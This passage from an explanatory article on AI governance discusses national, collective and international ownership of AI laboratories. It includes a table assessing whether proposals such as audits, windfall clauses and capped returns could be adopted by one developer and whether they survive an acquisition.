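*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) goes further and suggests turning the main AI laboratories into collectively owned nonprofits. It also argues that, because AI affects all of humanity, there is a strong case for national ownership or for an international institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory. National ownership would remove private investors' pressure for profit, but the government would then be regulating itself, and it might want military or economic advantage as much as investors want returns.

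At CERN each member state has one vote on the governing council, so no country can run the laboratory alone. An international AI developer governed this way would need far more money than CERN, which costs less to run for a year than Anthropic expected to pay SpaceX for a month of computing. It would also be just another competitor unless governments restrained private developers. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis accepted the need for such restraint in their 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI. That would eliminate rivals if the United States and China both agreed, but it would also put the most powerful AI systems under one institution's control.

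### What a developer could adopt alone

The table's last column shows whether a proposal would still achieve its own purpose if other developers ignored it, not whether it would slow the whole industry.

| Proposal | Can one company adopt it alone? | Does it survive an acquisition? | Does it work if rivals don't adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight office | Yes | Only if the mission holder keeps its power | Yes |
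| Internal audit | Yes | The buyer can weaken it | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, with willing evaluators | Until the contract ends | Yes |
| Outsiders' right to sue | Yes, by contract | If the contract binds the buyer | Yes |
| Published trust agreements | Yes, if the other parties agree | Readers keep the text, but the trust may end | Yes |
| Audit law | No | Yes, if the buyer is also covered | Yes |
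| Private certification | No, it needs a statute | If the buyer stays certified | Yes |
| Windfall clause | Yes | If the contract binds the buyer | Yes, but investors may prefer rivals |
| Pay tied to safety | Yes | No, the buyer sets pay | Yes |
| Capped returns | Only if investors accept | Depends on the contract | Only if investors don't go elsewhere |
| Directors elected by staff or the public | Usually needs shareholders' consent | No, unless they can block the sale | Yes |
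| Public ownership | No | The government can refuse to sell | Only at that developer |
| International developer | No | Member states can refuse to sell | Poorly |

A developer could make several of these proposals harder for a buyer to undo by requiring the mission holder's consent to any sale. OpenAI's Foundation already has that right, so it could refuse a buyer who would not keep the evaluators and auditors. Anthropic's trust is not known to have such a right.
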